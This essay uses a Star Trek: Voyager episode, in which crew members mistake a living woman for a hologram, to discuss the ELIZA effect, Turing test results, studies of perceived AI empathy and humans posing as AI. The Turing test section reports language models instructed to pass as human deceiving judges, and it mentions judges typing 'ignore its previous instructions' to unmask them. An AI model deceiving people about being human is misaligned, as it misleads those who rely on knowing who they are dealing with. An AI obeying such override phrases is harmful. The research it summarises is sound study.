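Wright suggested within a week of the broadcast that the episode might be an allegory of the internet. He was thinking of people who use email or chat rooms to confide in friends they have never met. They decide how much to reveal, and others judge them by their thoughts instead of their photographs. He thought this made them "at once more and less ourselves online". He also thought it made rejection worse, because being rejected seemed to be a rejection of the inner self, and he believed Marayna felt this when Tuvok turned her down. Most online conversation was still in text, but Wright knew of services where users could appear as a supermodel or a frog, and he saw the holodeck as the next step.

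Mooney dislikes most of the episode but thinks the avatar was a great idea and ahead of its time. He would have liked a story about how closely the woman at the resort resembles the one controlling her. Wright assumes Marayna chose her image to please the average human male. DeCandido is unimpressed that she appears as a blond, blue-eyed white woman among the resort's Pacific Islanders.

The reader DS9Continuing, also at Reactor, offered a less friendly version of the internet reading, in which Marayna becomes an online troll and stalker when her approach fails. Tuvok then in effect tells her to leave the basement and meet people in person.

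Whatever Menosky had in mind, both versions describe Marayna well but fit Kim and Tuvok less well. A person in a chat room in 1997 generally knew that somebody was typing the replies and could be wrong only about who it was, whereas Kim and Tuvok think nobody is there.

### The last scene

As Tuvok beams away, Marayna asks whether he is destined to be alone forever. Later, playing kal-toh alone in his quarters, he stops mid-game and takes the board to the holodeck, where Kim is reading. Kim, still a little bitter, asks whether this is the game that is too complex for humans, but he accepts Tuvok's apology, and they begin a lesson that could take years. In the *Star Trek: Monthly* interview, Russ said that Tuvok had learned from the alien woman about sharing activities with other people.

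Wright enjoyed the moment when Kim and Tuvok refuse the resort woman at the same time. They had given opposite answers when Marayna asked whether they were friends and whether they would come to the luau, so Wright took their agreement as an encouraging sign. Mooney calls the moment a "cringy creepy joke".

Wright correctly explains how the joke works, since the earlier double answers set it up. Mooney objects to its target, and he has a point. The woman has only asked to join a game, and the men refuse her because of what somebody else did. They might reasonably be wary of a stranger at the resort by now, but neither tries to find out who she is.

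## Real cases of taking programs for people and people for programs

People in a conversation can credit a program with a mind it lacks, or they can take a person for a program. Voyager's officers fear that they have met a new machine mind, but Kim and Tuvok have already made the second mistake at the resort. They talk for hours with a living woman, and both believe she is a program.

Critics have compared Marayna with online friends and stalkers, but apparently not with chatbots or the people who sometimes operate them. The closest comparison is in an essay by Peggy Vermeesch on *Star Trek*'s holograms and attachment to artificial intelligence. It refers to "Fair Haven", a later *Voyager* episode in which Janeway reprograms a holographic man to suit her. Janeway knows he is a program, so the question of a hidden operator does not arise.

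### ELIZA and ChatGPT

The first error, taking a program for a person, is known as the ELIZA effect, after a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for key words and used fixed rules to turn the user's input into a question or an invitation to go on. Although it understood nothing, some users responded as if it understood them.

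Modern chatbots are far more capable, and many people are at least open to the idea that they have minds. Clara Colombatto of the University of Waterloo and Steve Fleming of University College London asked 300 people in the United States whether ChatGPT could be conscious, reason, plan or feel emotions. Futurism reported in 2024 that two-thirds believed it was conscious, but that is probably too strong. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, which introduces a larger survey in Poland, describes the American result as most adults attributing "at least some" consciousness to ChatGPT. People can think a chatbot may have some slight experience without being in Kim's position or falling in love with it.

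Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to think it conscious. The survey can't show whether using it persuades people that it is conscious, or whether people who already see it as somebody use it more because they enjoy talking to it.

The poll also can't show that the respondents were wrong, because it only counts opinions. The argument that they were wrong comes from scientists. The Polish researchers cite a scientific consensus that current systems are not conscious, and if that is right, many of the respondents were mistaking programs for people.

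### Judges who took people for machines

The second error, taking a person for a program, is harder to study because it requires putting a real person where others might make that mistake. The Turing test happens to do this. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to find out whether a machine could match human intelligence. In the standard form, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time and decides which is the person. The person tries to convince the judge that they are human, and the machine is programmed to do the same.

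Researchers usually report how often judges mistake the machine for the person. Because each judge is choosing between one machine and one person, every such mistake also means taking the person for the machine.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the test with 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw both conversations side by side and had five minutes. The median game had eight messages.

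The machines were ELIZA and three large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Some received only background such as recent news and short instructions to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

Jones and Bergen then ran a longer version with 205 new participants from Prolific, who had to talk for the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5. The counts below combine the students and the Prolific participants in the five-minute games.

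| Machine | Length | Games | Judge took the person for the machine | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 min | 254 | 185 | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 5 min | 247 | 139 | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1, short instructions | 5 min | 123 | 47 | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.5, short instructions | 5 min | 141 | 50 | 35.5% |
| ELIZA | 5 min | 133 | 31 | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o, short instructions | 5 min | 125 | 27 | 21.6% |
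| GPT-5 with persona | 15 min | 150 | 89 | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 15 min | 151 | 84 | 55.6% |
| ELIZA | 15 min | 95 | 16 | 16.8% |

In the five-minute games alone, judges mistook a real person for the machine 479 times out of 1,023. Against GPT-4.5 with its persona, they did much worse than chance. GPT-5's lead was only marginally significant, but the judges clearly still did poorly with ten extra minutes.

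These figures overstate how often a person would seem mechanical in ordinary life, because a judge who found both witnesses human still had to call one of them a machine. Some of the 479 verdicts must have meant only that the other witness seemed slightly more human. Tuvok's flat statement that Marayna is non-sentient is a much stronger judgment. But the human witnesses also had an advantage over Marayna, because their judges knew that exactly one of the two was a person, while everyone on the holodeck expected the staff to be software.

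In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones describes the Turing test as "a game about lying for the models", since the human witnesses can simply be themselves. In the episode, the person lied instead. Marayna posed as a friendly hostess so that people would mistake her for a program. Her success is hardly surprising, since so many human witnesses in the test tried their best to convince a judge that they were human and failed.

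The judges' methods would not have helped Tuvok much, since they resembled his long talk with Marayna about solitude and friendship. The judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in about half. Questions about human experience were among the least effective, perhaps because the models were trained on a great deal of writing about such experiences. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this. It isn't clear that these tactics themselves helped, since the judges who used them may simply have been better at the game.

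Ignorance was a better clue. Jones and Bergen found that judges were often right when they picked a witness as human for not knowing something. Marayna's clumsy first moves at kal-toh were a weak clue of this kind, since GPT-4.5 presumably feigned ignorance as part of its persona.

Judges who knew a lot about language models, or often used chatbots, were not consistently better than the rest at telling people from programs. The students did somewhat better than the Prolific participants, possibly because they could ask a fellow student about campus life. Kim and Tuvok had no shared background they could ask the stranger from the nebula about.

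Some people chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. They were judging it by their expectations of a machine as well as of a person. Tuvok also had expectations of a subroutine, and Marayna met them well enough as long as she stayed at the resort and was pleasant to the guests.

### The same words under another label

The Turing test shows how people come to mistake a program for a person or a person for a program. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine experiments, with 6,282 participants, on how the label "human" or "AI" affects the rest of the conversation.

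In the basic version, participants described a recent emotional experience. The researchers told some of them that another participant would reply and others that an AI would. After a minute, everyone received a reply from an AI instructed to respond to their particular experience with understanding, shared feeling and concern. Those who thought the reply came from a person rated it as more empathic and supportive, and it left them with more positive feelings.

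The effect was real but modest. In the first experiment the gap was 0.34 standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary between participants. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random participant from the "human" group would give a higher rating than a random one from the "AI" group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

The result has held up in a small independent test. In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025), a student at Stanford, repeated the first experiment with a newer model and analyzed the answers of 272 people. The gap was somewhat larger, at 0.47 standard deviations. Still, even participants who believed that an AI had written their reply rated it above 8 out of 10 on average.

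Being told whether a person or an AI wrote a reply matters more for some kinds of empathy than for others. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes how Rubin and colleagues had the AI write replies that each emphasized one kind. When a reply mainly showed an understanding of the participant's feelings, the label made almost no difference. When it expressed shared feeling or a wish to help, participants rated it higher if they thought a person had written it.

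Tuvok divides Marayna's remarks in much the same way. He admires her insight while he believes she is a program, but once Kim objects, he sets aside everything she has said about friendship.

Tuvok is then ready to delete Marayna, which goes much further than anything people did in the experiments. Rubin and colleagues measured how people felt about a reply, not what they would be willing to do to its author. Someone who rates an AI's sympathy 8 out of 10 might still close the window without a thought, or might feel bad about it. The experiments help explain why Tuvok could enjoy Marayna's company and discount her feelings. But his readiness to delete her depends on what he thinks he owes a program, which they didn't test.

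An AI wrote all the replies, so the misled participants were those who thought a person had written to them, whereas Marayna was a person presented as a program. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, reports that people tend to rate AI's words as more empathic than human ones, but rate words lower when they think an AI wrote them. If the two effects simply add up, a person mistaken for a program would be rated lower both for writing less polished sentences than an AI and for seeming to be one.

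People apply some of this discount even without an AI label. Rubin and colleagues found that participants in the "human" group judged the reply less empathic when they suspected that the other person had used AI to help. Zhao saw a tendency in the same direction, but it was too weak to tell from chance in the smaller sample. Anat Perry, one of Rubin's coauthors, worries in European Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that messages may stop seeming sincere once people assume that AI writes all of them. Jones's advice to be less sure that a stranger online is human is sensible, but people who follow it will sometimes discount a sincere stranger.

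Many people still prefer a person when given the choice. Some participants chose to wait for a human reply when an AI's was available immediately, and some waited just to have a human read their story, without any reply. Marayna would probably have understood their preference, since she wanted a real companion even though she had access to simulated ones on passing ships.

### People working behind the software

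Companies have sometimes used people to do work that customers thought software was doing. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Nate offered one-tap purchases on any shopping site, and Saniger told investors that AI did the work. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the automation rate was effectively zero. Hundreds of contractors in a call center in the Philippines allegedly filled in the orders by hand. Saniger raised more than $40 million, partly because of his claims about AI.

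The US Securities and Exchange Commission has brought a parallel civil case. Each criminal charge carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. Reports of a later plea or verdict are hard to find, so the account above should still be treated as an allegation, and Saniger is legally presumed innocent.

If the allegations are true, Nate's customers mistook people for a program whenever they bought sneakers. The mistake did them little harm, because they wanted the shoes and didn't care who typed the address. The prosecutors' case is about the investors, who were paying for technology that didn't work.

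The mistake matters more when the service is companionship. *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy* (2025) describes this work from the operator's side, based on Michael Geoffrey Asia's own experience and interviews with seven colleagues. Asia, who lives in Nairobi, was labeling data for AI companies when colleagues mentioned that chat moderation paid. The job turned out to involve playing many invented people in romantic conversations with strangers, according to Muldowney and Bender's *Report Reveals the Devastating Cost of AI Intimacy* (2025). Asia writes that layers of subcontractors hide who is responsible, and that the industry calls the work simple even though it demands a careful emotional performance.

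How closely this resembles Marayna's case depends on what the customers believed. Wilkins's *AI "Companion Bots" Actually Run by Exploited Kenyans, Worker Claims* presents the personas as supposed AI companions. Customers who believed that were in Kim's position: they had feelings for what seemed to be a program, while a stranger read every word. Customers who took the persona for a real admirer were more like the people in Wright's chat rooms, wrong only about who was typing. One worker's testimony and seven interviews can't show how common either situation is.

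The operators also had different motives. Marayna deceived the crew because she was lonely, whereas Asia was paid to deceive strangers while family slept a few meters away. Asia might have been relieved if a stranger had ended a conversation as coldly as Tuvok did.

### Following the signal

The signal Torres finds leads to a living woman, so the hologram differs from a chatbot, whose replies normally come from a model running on a company's computers. Tracing a reply to the model rules out a hidden human operator, but it doesn't show whether the model is sentient.

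Of the three explanations for Marayna, the trace would rule out only the avatar. It wouldn't change how likely the ordinary program is relative to the sentient one. Clever conversation doesn't easily distinguish those two either. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, points out that a machine can pass the Turing test without being conscious, because the test measures how well it meets people's expectations of a human in a chat. Getting further would require evidence about what goes on inside the model and a good theory of which processes produce a mind.

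Tracing the source can also lead to more than one author. Nate allegedly added some simple bots in late 2021 while its human teams kept working, so either might have handled a customer's order. A message from a friend may also be written partly by the friend and partly by a model, as some of Rubin's participants suspected.

Most people can't run the trace. Torres could because the holodeck belonged to her ship and she knew how to read its controls, but Nate's customers saw only an app. The company had a dashboard showing its automation rate, but according to the indictment, Saniger restricted access to it and told employees who asked that the figures were a trade secret.
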